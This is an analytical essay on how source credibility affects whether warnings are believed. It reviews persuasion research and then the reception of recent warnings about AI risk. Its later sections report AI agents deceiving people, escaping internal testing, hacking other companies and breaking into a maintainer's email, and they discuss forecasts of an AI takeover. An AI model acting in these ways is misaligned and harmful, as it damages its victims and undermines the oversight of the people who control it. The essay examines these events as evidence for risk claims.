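Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on controversial questions of the day. Each article came with either a trusted or a distrusted source. One discussed whether a practical atomic submarine could be built yet. Some students read that its author was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others read the same text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

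The researchers asked the students for their opinions five days before the reading, immediately afterward and four weeks later. The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. The table shows the net change in opinion, which is the percentage of cases in which students moved toward the article's position minus the percentage in which they moved away.

| Topic | Trusted source, at once | Distrusted source, at once | Trusted source, four weeks later | Distrusted source, four weeks later |
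|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamine sales | 22.6 | 13.3 | 16.1 | 20.0 |
| Atomic submarines | 36.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 13.9 |
| Steel shortage | 22.9 | −3.8 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Future of movie theaters | 12.9 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| Average | 23.0 | 6.6 | 12.3 | 14.0 |

At first, a trusted name made an article more than three times as persuasive on average, but the effect varied a lot by topic. Oppenheimer persuaded many students and *Pravda* had no net effect, while a movie-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine about the future of movie theaters. Perhaps the students thought a gossip columnist would know about movies. Each figure for a single topic comes from only 25 to 36 students, so chance could also explain this reversal.

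Students learned about the same amount from both kinds of source, correctly answering an average of 3.4 out of 4 factual questions for trusted sources and 3.3 for distrusted ones. The distrusted articles therefore failed at the second step of uptake, belief. Hovland and Weiss sum up the reaction as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it".

The source also affected how students judged the evidence. Among those who already agreed with an article, 72% thought the facts justified its conclusion when the source was trusted and 51% when it wasn't. Among those who disagreed or were undecided, the figures were 50% and 37%. A reader who calls a report's evidence weak may be reacting partly to who sent it and partly to their own prior opinion.

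Four weeks later, the trusted sources were no more persuasive than the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss argue that distrust had at first kept readers from accepting the content, but that readers gradually stopped connecting it with its source. A delayed increase in agreement with a distrusted source is called the sleeper effect. The evidence for this increase is weaker than the evidence that the gap between the sources narrowed, because the significance test compared how the two groups changed and did not test the distrusted sources' rise on its own.

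Hovland and Weiss did not include articles without a named source, so they could not tell whether trusted names had helped or distrusted names had hurt. Huber and colleagues included an anonymous version of their finance paper and found that a name could help or hurt.

The sleeper effect is more likely to matter for a public warning than for a vulnerability report. Someone who dismissed a warning because of its author may remember the argument a month later and take it more seriously. Hovland and Weiss expected the effect to weaken or vanish if something reminded people of the source, and a bug tracker keeps the reporter's name on the report. An analyst who has closed a report also has little reason to think about it again.

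### When people look past the speaker

The two-route account of persuasion predicts that people rely less on a speaker's standing when they have a reason to think about the arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording arguing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate.

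The researchers varied three things. They told half the students that the university might introduce the exam the following year, and the other half that any change would come in ten years, long after they had left. They attributed the proposal either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. The recording contained either eight strong arguments, with statistics and other data, or eight weak ones, such as the story of a friend who took such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

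The scores below show support for the exam in units of roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how much people's opinions typically differ. A separate group that heard no recording scored −0.18.

| Arguments and source | Exam might start next year | Exam might start in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, from the commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, from the high school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
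| Weak, from the commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, from the high school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When students might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 units on average and the commission's name by only 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, strong arguments raised support by 0.3 and the commission's name by 0.7. The evidence that arguments matter more to people with a stake is fairly good, but the finding that expertise matters less to them only just reached statistical significance, so one experiment of this size can't settle it.

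Chaiken had found a similar pattern with likable and dislikable speakers, who gave either two arguments or six. Listeners with little at stake responded more to how likable the speaker was, and those with more at stake responded more to the number of arguments. But Petty and colleagues pointed out that people can count arguments without thinking about them, so a longer message, like a likable speaker, may persuade people who haven't weighed the arguments. To avoid this problem, they used eight arguments in every recording. The same problem arises in triage, where an AI-written report can list many impressive-looking points that don't hold up.

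The students also judged the speaker by his arguments. On an 11-point scale, they rated his qualifications 1.1 points higher when they thought the proposal came from the commission, but 2.7 points higher when the arguments were strong. A newcomer with good evidence may therefore gain credibility with anyone who reads the report carefully.

A security analyst with a serious report is more like the students who might face the exam the next year. The analyst has a professional reason to judge it correctly and often knows more about the subject than the students did. But the analyst may have 50 other reports waiting, whereas every student had time to hear the whole recording. An official who hears that AI might cause a disaster in ten years may be more like the students who would not face the exam, since somebody else will probably hold the job by then. The official could easily spend less time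 on the arguments and give more weight to who made them.

### Speaking against one's own interest

People generally find speakers more convincing who seem to have nothing to gain, or even something to lose. In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*.

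Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) examined why this happens. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their experiment. Participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or slowly and risk permanent damage to the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of protecting the river. The researchers varied whether he had worked with industrial or environmental interests, and whether he spoke to company workers or to environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

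These details gave participants two reasons for doubt. If the lawyer had an environmental background, they thought he was sincere but had a one-sided view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. If he was addressing environmentalists, they thought he might be saying what the audience wanted to hear, which the researchers called a reporting bias. Either suspicion made the speech less persuasive. The lawyer was more convincing when he took the environmental side despite having an industrial background or speaking to the company's workers, because the facts then seemed the most likely reason for his position.

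It can be sensible to give a warning more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a product has a serious flaw. A firm that sells protection against such flaws would announce one 90% of the time if it existed and 45% of the time if it didn't. An engineer at the company that makes the product would announce one 30% of the time if it existed and 3% of the time if it didn't. The security firm's announcement is twice as likely if the flaw is real, so it raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 18%. The engineer's is ten times as likely, so it raises the probability to about 53%, even though the engineer is much less likely to report a real flaw.

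The effect doesn't always appear. Wood cites an experiment by Koeske and Crano (1968) in which a speaker who took the expected position lost a little credibility but persuaded people as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. Wood also suggests that speaking against expectations may not help when the claim is very far from what listeners already believe, because they will look for some other explanation. A warning that AI could kill everyone is a likely example. If an AI company's own staff give the warning, some listeners may decide that they are trying to make the product sound powerful, and so no longer see them as speaking against their interest.

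A suspected motive can also lead people to adjust a claim instead of rejecting it. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, ran five experiments in which people estimated the value of imaginary used cars. The participants saw the car's standard guidebook price, estimates from people who had examined it, or both. These people differed in how much they knew about cars, and could be friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. A simplified version of the model that fitted the answers is

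$$\text{judged value} = \frac{w_0 G + w\,(E - b)}{w_0 + w}$$

where *G* is the guidebook price, *E* is the adviser's estimate and *b* is the amount that the judge takes off for bias. The weights $w_0$ and *w* are how much the judge relies on the guidebook and on the adviser, and *w* is larger for an expert.

Suppose the guidebook price is $5,000, the seller's friend says $6,000, and the judge takes $400 off the friend's estimate for bias. If the friend's estimate has the same weight as the guidebook price, the judged value is $5,300, instead of $5,500 without the suspicion of bias. If the friend is an expert whose estimate has three times the guidebook's weight, the judged value is $5,450 instead of $5,750. The suspicion lowers the result by $200 in the first case and $300 in the second, so bias matters more when the adviser is an expert. The biased expert still has more influence than the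 biased amateur.

Analysts who suspect a security firm's motive could likewise lower its severity estimate but still run the code that reproduces the bug. Research on speakers' motives is less useful for bug bounties, because no reporter there is speaking against their own interest.

### Aggressive and enthusiastic language

König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, showed people a scientific debate online in which one speaker used either neutral or aggressive language. They introduced him to some viewers as a scientist and to others as a lobbyist. When he used aggressive language, viewers found him less trustworthy and his information less credible, and felt they had learned less. They also trusted the lobbyist less than the scientist, but found his information just as credible.

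Aggression can also harm the reputation of both sides. In *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues had 222 prospective teachers read a newspaper article about two scientific experts who disagreed. Those who read an uncivil version rated both experts lower on expertise, integrity and good intentions than those who read a civil version did. But the two groups gave similar ratings of how useful the findings might be in a classroom, so the harm was milder than in König and Jucks's study.

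A very positive tone can also arouse suspicion. In *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, people who read health advice in an online forum found the author more manipulative and less sincere, and the advice less credible, when the language was positive rather than neutral. Whether the author was a scientist or a lobbyist made no significant difference this time, although the lobbyist scored lower on every measure of trustworthiness. The researchers suggest that readers may have paid little attention to the author's job because it appeared in just one sentence at the beginning.

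These experiments don't support the idea that people take a warning more seriously when it sounds more alarmed. However, they tested anger and positivity rather than fear, and people may expect politeness in a debate but not from someone reporting an emergency. They also measured what people thought of a message they had already received. An angry post might lower its author's credibility but attract many more readers, which could be better overall for a reporter the vendor has ignored for months.

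Security staff probably dislike aggressive messages as much as anyone else. Some of the open-source maintainers Ayala and colleagues interviewed admitted that even ordinary reports made them feel attacked. But rudeness is most likely to hurt a report before anyone runs the reproducer, or when the flaw is intermittent and the analyst has to decide how many times to try to reproduce it.

*Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* cites research by Thon and Jucks in which forum readers trusted authors more when they wrote "heart attack" instead of "myocardial infarction". Plain words seem to help with the general public, but this result probably doesn't carry over to security staff. A security analyst will usually know the technical terms and may take their correct use as a sign that the reporter understands the flaw.

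### Admitting uncertainty

People who issue warnings may worry that admitting doubt will give others an excuse to ignore them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and then on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The range did not significantly affect trust in the figure, but the verbal statement reduced it considerably.

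The researchers later combined the results of all four online experiments. They expressed each effect as a *d* value, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Effect compared with giving no uncertainty | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

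If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.55 means that about 65% of the time, someone who read the statement in words would trust the figure less than someone who read no statement. If there were no difference, this would be 50%. For the numerical range, it would be about 54%. Neither format reduced trust in the people behind the figure by much.

Readers can reasonably lose some trust in a figure when it is uncertain. Readers who saw the range could tell that the true number of unemployed people was probably within about 5% of the estimate. Those who saw only the words "somewhat higher or lower" had good reason to be more doubtful, because the phrase could mean almost anything.

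People paid little attention to the size of the uncertainty. In the second experiment, the researchers halved and doubled the range and changed the wording to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. None of these changes significantly affected how uncertain the figure seemed. Without context, readers may not know whether a range is wide. Adding only the word "estimated" had almost no effect, apparently because people didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

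The fourth experiment used figures on immigration, a subject that divides British opinion. People with negative attitudes toward immigration trusted the figures less overall, but a statement of uncertainty affected them about as much as it affected other people. This is somewhat reassuring for people who warn about contested subjects, though a monthly statistic is much less contentious than a prediction of catastrophe.

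In the test on the BBC website, researchers randomly showed readers one of three versions of a real article about unemployment, and 1,531 people answered questions about it. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to the reported rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain, but did not significantly reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers already trusted the statisticians, so people who are suspicious of them might react differently.

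A larger experiment has since given similar results. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people statistics about COVID-19. Adding a range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

These averages could hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. It also describes small focus groups about breast cancer screening, in which women with less education found a range confusing and trusted the information less, while those with more education generally wanted to see it. Security staff work with probabilities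 more than most people do, so they may react more like the women with more education.

Mild hedging may even help. In an experiment by Mayweg-Paus and Jucks (cited in *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*), readers were more willing to accept a health article that used phrases such as "is presumably similar" than one that stated everything as fact. The AI reviewers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested marked down hedged papers, but those papers hedged far more heavily. A reporter who writes that an attack worked in 6 of 20 attempts should therefore lose little credibility with a human reader. The figure also gives an analyst a much better idea of how many times to try the attack than "sometimes works" would.

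This evidence is weaker for forecasts. van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about present facts, which they distinguish from uncertainty about the future, a kind people generally dislike when they have to make a decision. An unemployment figure also comes from an agreed method. If an expert says that the chance of an AI disaster is between 5% and 30%, readers may doubt that anyone can estimate it, and giving a range won't remove that doubt.

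### False alarms

People who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next warning. Tornado warnings are a useful test because the authorities issue many of them and most people can't check the danger for themselves. Simmons and Sutter (2009) linked higher rates of false tornado warnings in the United States to more casualties. Some later research on how people respond to warnings did not find that false alarms made them less responsive.

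The findings may differ because they concern different outcomes. Casualties depend on housing, how much notice people get, and whether they believe the warning. If places with many false alarms also have weaker houses, they could suffer more casualties even if residents respond just as well. Surveys of residents measure the response more directly, but people may misremember or misreport what they did. Residents may also not know how often local warnings have been wrong, in which case the official false-alarm rate would have little influence on them.

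A small drop in response to warnings can also cause a proportionally larger rise in casualties. If false alarms reduce the share of people who take shelter from 60% to 54%, the share left exposed rises from 40% to 46%, a 15% increase. A small survey could easily miss a six-point drop in sheltering.

There is also a good reason for people to keep responding after many false alarms. Taking shelter makes sense when

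$$p \times L > C$$

where *p* is the probability that the warning is right, *L* is the harm that shelter would prevent and *C* is the cost of sheltering. If the harm is 100 times the cost, people should take shelter whenever *p* is above 1%. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 70% to 85% halves *p* from 30% to 15%, but doesn't come close to changing the decision.

Triage staff have more reason than residents who hear tornado warnings to become skeptical, because false reports burden them more and the harm at stake is often smaller. At curl, each report usually took up several maintainers' time, and most of the valid ones described minor vulnerabilities. Staff also see how each investigation ends, so they know their false-alarm rate much better than residents know the rate for local tornado warnings. But staff may apply what they learn to the wrong people. Residents usually hear tornado warnings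 from the same authority, whereas a vendor hears from thousands of unconnected strangers, so a newcomer's first report may get less attention because of false reports that other people sent.

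## How recent public warnings about AI were received

The public also hears AI warnings from many unconnected people. Most of these warnings concern events that haven't happened, so nobody can yet count them as hits or false alarms.

One early warning came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. None of the leading developers paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July, which gave critics a reason to doubt his motives.

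In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published one sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The sentence contained no evidence, so readers had little to judge it by except who had signed.

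### Two claims about AI and crime

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Supporters could point out that only Anthropic had the records of what its model did. The company also made the unflattering admission that Claude had sometimes invented results and misled the attackers.

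Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report named no victims and omitted the usual technical traces, such as network addresses, that would have let other companies check their own systems. Anthropic also recommended AI for defense, and some critics called the report marketing. The AI scientist Yann LeCun suggested that Anthropic wanted regulation that would hurt open models. A committee of the US House of Representatives still asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify.

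The critics' objection to the evidence was reasonable. The attackers had relied mostly on common tools, which leave few distinctive traces, but that explains only part of the gap in the evidence. In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped internal testing and hacked other companies. This makes it more plausible that an AI could have done most of the work in the 2025 attack, though it can't confirm who the attackers were.

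The other claim came from researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells AI security products. They stated in a 2025 working paper that about 80% of the ransomware attacks they examined were AI-driven. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) MIT Sloan's website repeated the figure in a headline. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont then pointed out that the paper attributed AI use to nearly every major ransomware gang without good evidence, and Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, ridiculed it. MIT withdrew the paper that autumn.

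The same evidence from an unknown author would probably have attracted far less attention. The prestigious name helped a weak claim spread, and the claim was corrected because it concerned past attacks that specialists had investigated themselves.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that his argument was narrower than that phrase suggests. Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate under such competitive pressure, but did not call it fake, and he thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

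*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Better-known people had said much the same to far smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the post with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million in 48 hours.

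Coxon's personal reputation can't explain the difference, since he had never spoken publicly about his fears and this was his first post on X, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. His employer's name can't explain it either, because Sharma had left the same company seven months earlier. Presentation may explain a little of it. Sharma's letter, as Tech Brew (2026) described it, ran to two pages with footnotes and discussed crises beyond AI, while Coxon's message was blunt and easy to quote.

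Timing probably mattered more. The July hacks had given people a concrete example of AI out of control, and public anger about data centers was growing. Coxon also had some help from media coverage. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, notes that The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive story ready before Coxon's post went up, and that a prominent AI forecaster appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert considers this normal media work and thinks nobody involved expected such a large response.

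A large audience is also weak evidence that a claim is true. Lichtenberg cites research on information cascades, in which people copy those who went before them instead of relying on their own judgment. Suppose each person has a private hunch about a claim, and hunches are right 60% of the time. If the first two people both endorse the claim, a third person whose hunch says otherwise should still side with them:

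$$\text{odds that the claim is true} = \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 1.5$$

Everyone after that will endorse it too, whatever they privately think, so further endorsements add no information. If the claim is false, the crowd will still endorse it about 31% of the time, which is only a little better than asking one person, who would be wrong 40% of the time.

Endorsements from Coxon's colleagues carry more weight because they had seen some of the same things. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic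 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). But Hubinger's percentage was a personal estimate about future systems. He judged current models to be low-risk (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

Critics mostly attacked the lack of evidence. The journalist Taylor Lorenz complained that Coxon had given no proof of specific negligence that anyone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, since what he revealed was already public. Forlini quotes both and largely agrees, though she still sees value in the warning.

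Coxon's account supports this criticism. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but was worried about what pressure would lead it to do later. His claim that the company was acting irresponsibly was therefore a judgment about the race, and a leaked email could not have settled whether he was right.

Other critics attacked the people giving the warnings. Lambert describes attempts to discredit Coxon with details of his account and personal life, and calls these attempts unhelpful. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, recounts accusations that people who warn about AI belong to a paid influence campaign, and argues that industry insiders with their own interests were amplifying this story. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings. A message's funding is a reason to check it carefully,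 but in this dispute that applies to both sides.

### What a resignation costs

Supporters treated Coxon's departure as a sign of sincerity because it cost him money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation.

Coxon did give up money, but the sacrifice is easy to overstate because he had been at Anthropic for only four months and still held shares in OpenAI. He could profit if frightening warnings make AI companies look more valuable, or lose money if they lead to strict regulation. His finances therefore don't clearly support either suspicion, and his sacrifice shows at most that he believed what he said.

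The less generous reading of a resignation is that it reflects a grievance. Little supports this reading in Coxon's case, since he described no personal quarrel with Anthropic. It fits some earlier departures better: Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI, and Zoë Hitzig left the company in February 2026 over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. But a safety researcher who keeps losing arguments about safety is likely to have a grievance, and what they saw during those arguments may be good evidence. When judging a warning, readers would learn more from what the arguments were about than from whether the researcher left angry.

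A bigger problem is that resignations come from the most worried employees. If 1% of a company's 5,000 staff are convinced that disaster is near, that is 50 potential resignations, even if the other 4,950 have good reasons to disagree. A statement signed by many employees is better evidence of opinion inside the companies. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter got much less attention than Coxon did.

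### Christiano and Hinton in Toronto

When Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk from AI to an acceptable level, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). He had helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, led alignment research at OpenAI, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

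On November 9, in the first of three public lectures that Hinton hosted in Toronto, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if developers went as fast as possible. A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if companies raced ahead without precautions.

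These numbers fit together. If the risk were the same every year, a coin flip over three years would mean a yearly risk *r* of about 21%:

$$1 - (1 - r)^3 = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.21$$

Christiano thinks much of the risk comes after the first year, so one would expect a first-year figure somewhat above 10% for the fast scenario. But Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, applied the coin toss to "the next year or so". Readers of that article saw a much more extreme claim than the Toronto audience heard, and may have found it easier to dismiss.

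Journalists also gave readers different cues about Christiano's credibility. Wilkins and Gibbs identified him in their headlines as an OpenAI board member, which invites suspicion about his motives as well as respect for his access. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) called him "formerly of OpenAI" and did not mention the board, so her readers could take him for an independent expert.

Unlike Coxon, Christiano pointed to specific events. He described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code, invented a second user to vouch for it, and broke into the email of the software's maintainer. He also discussed how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano also told Patel "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got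 inside the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Outsiders can investigate these events, which are good evidence that AI agents sometimes deceive people and that the companies' security is weak. The step from this evidence to a takeover within three years relies on Christiano's judgment and assumes that capabilities will keep growing quickly and that nobody will find a reliable method of control in time. An expert could accept that every incident happened and still doubt either assumption.

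Hinton argued mostly from general principles. He said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to control it. He compared people supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. The comparison explains why control might be hard, but it can't show how likely a disaster is.

Hinton's supporters can cite his Nobel Prize and his role in creating the technology he warns about. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Leaving makes his warnings look less like promotion, but he may now know less than current staff about the newest unreleased models. Coxon, Christiano and Hinton illustrate a trade-off for listeners, because the people with the best access to evidence usually have the strongest ties to the companies.

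### Inside knowledge or promotion

The usual objection to warnings from inside AI companies is that they advertise the product, since a system that could overthrow a government must be extremely capable and investors pay for capability. Coxon anticipated this objection in his original post, writing that this was "not a marketing stunt". Huamani (2026) covered the post for the Associated Press.

Promotion could explain why a company would call its model dangerously good at hacking, but it is a poor explanation for an employee saying that the company has no plan to control its future products, or for Christiano's claim that unskilled intruders had got into its systems. Christiano also said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which would take at least months. A company trying to impress investors would have little reason to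 want its board member to say this. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few others shared his view.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that the technology analyst Azeem Azhar proposed testing Anthropic's sincerity by checking whether the documents for its stock market listing mentioned the danger. Anthropic's listing document did warn of existential risks to humanity, according to a Guardian article from later that month that Wells links to. But companies can face lawsuits for leaving a known risk out of such a document, so their lawyers tend to include even remote ones. Including the danger is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than omitting it would have been of insincerity.

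Wilkins raised a different objection, asking why Christiano was still on the board if he really believed that his company's products could wipe out humanity. One answer is that a person who expects a disaster may join the board to help prevent it, and Christiano sits on its safety committee. The objection is also a poor general rule. If listeners take staying as a sign that a speaker is insincere, and leaving as a sign that they have a grievance or no longer know what is going on, they will discount every insider, so the rule can't help them tell true warnings from false ones.

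Lambert's criticism is more useful here than the suspicion that the warnings are marketing, because it addresses how sincere insiders can still be wrong. He accepts that Coxon meant what he said, but argues that people at the leading labs, especially Anthropic, work in an atmosphere of almost religious intensity that distorts their judgment. Many of them bet on AI early and were repeatedly proved right about its progress, which Lambert thinks has made them too confident that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate. He considers the chance of extinction too low to be worth discussing, though he takes other AI disasters seriously.

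In Eagly and her colleagues' terms, Lambert suspects a knowledge bias, while people who call the warnings marketing suspect a reporting bias. The two suspicions call for different replies, since giving up shares answers the charge of marketing but doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. Inside knowledge also helps more with some claims than with others. An insider is well placed to know how often a model has escaped its test environment or whether the company's security works. An insider who predicts whether AI will take over by 2029 may have seen more of the trend than other people have, but is still forecasting.

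### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people immediately before and after they heard a warning about AI, which polls usually don't do. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on March 11, 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

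People estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The two figures are the midpoints of neighboring ranges, so this was the smallest possible rise in the median, and a few people moving up one range may have been enough to cause it. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

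| How much people had heard about the topic before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers changed their minds most. The groups started with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs. People who knew little may have relied more on Soares's standing and the Harvard setting, as two-route theories of persuasion predict. But they were also the most likely to be hearing an argument for the first time, and the survey can't separate these explanations because everyone heard the same speaker in the same room. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

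The audience was far from typical. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are probably already interested, and 93% of them agreed before it began that the risk should be a global priority. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded development, and their median answer was 5%. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the matched results. They include 40 who answered only the first survey, some of whom may have left because the talk did not impress them.

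The study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour thinking about the subject, or because they could tell what answer the speaker hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. Soares himself co-wrote the study. The result is decent evidence that an event like this can raise some people's estimates for at least an hour, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the arguments and how much from who made them.

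### Polls, bills and investigations

Reach is the easiest kind of uptake to count and the least informative. X can count one person's views of a post several times, and a view doesn't show that anyone read to the end. Coxon's 150 million views are therefore some evidence of how many people saw the post, but almost no evidence of whether they believed it.

Polls measure belief more directly. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in July 2023, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. These polls measured how many people accepted the claim, but not whether the famous signatories persuaded them. To find that out, a pollster would have to show the names to a randomly chosen half of the sample.

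Recent polls are even harder to interpret because people have several reasons to dislike the AI industry. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents opposed building data centers rapidly and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Someone with a rising power bill may welcome a warning about extinction without having thought much about superintelligence. Comparing polls from before and after a warning can also mislead. Opinion on data centers turned negative in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, but few people would attribute the change to his post.

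Politicians responded to Coxon within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026). The bill has not become law. The Trump administration had earlier resisted restraints on the industry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), but in October six AI companies signed an accord with the White House, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported.

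Some of this was already under way before Coxon's post and cannot be credited to it. Casar had written to Anthropic on August 10 about security incidents that the company disclosed in July. On September 2, six days before the post, Casar (2026) wrote again to complain that the company had not released the logs he asked for or fully answered most of his questions. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the chief executives of leading AI companies also called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon resigned. Later political action could be a response to them. Legislators may also support a bill because it is popular with voters, whether or not they believe the warning behind it.

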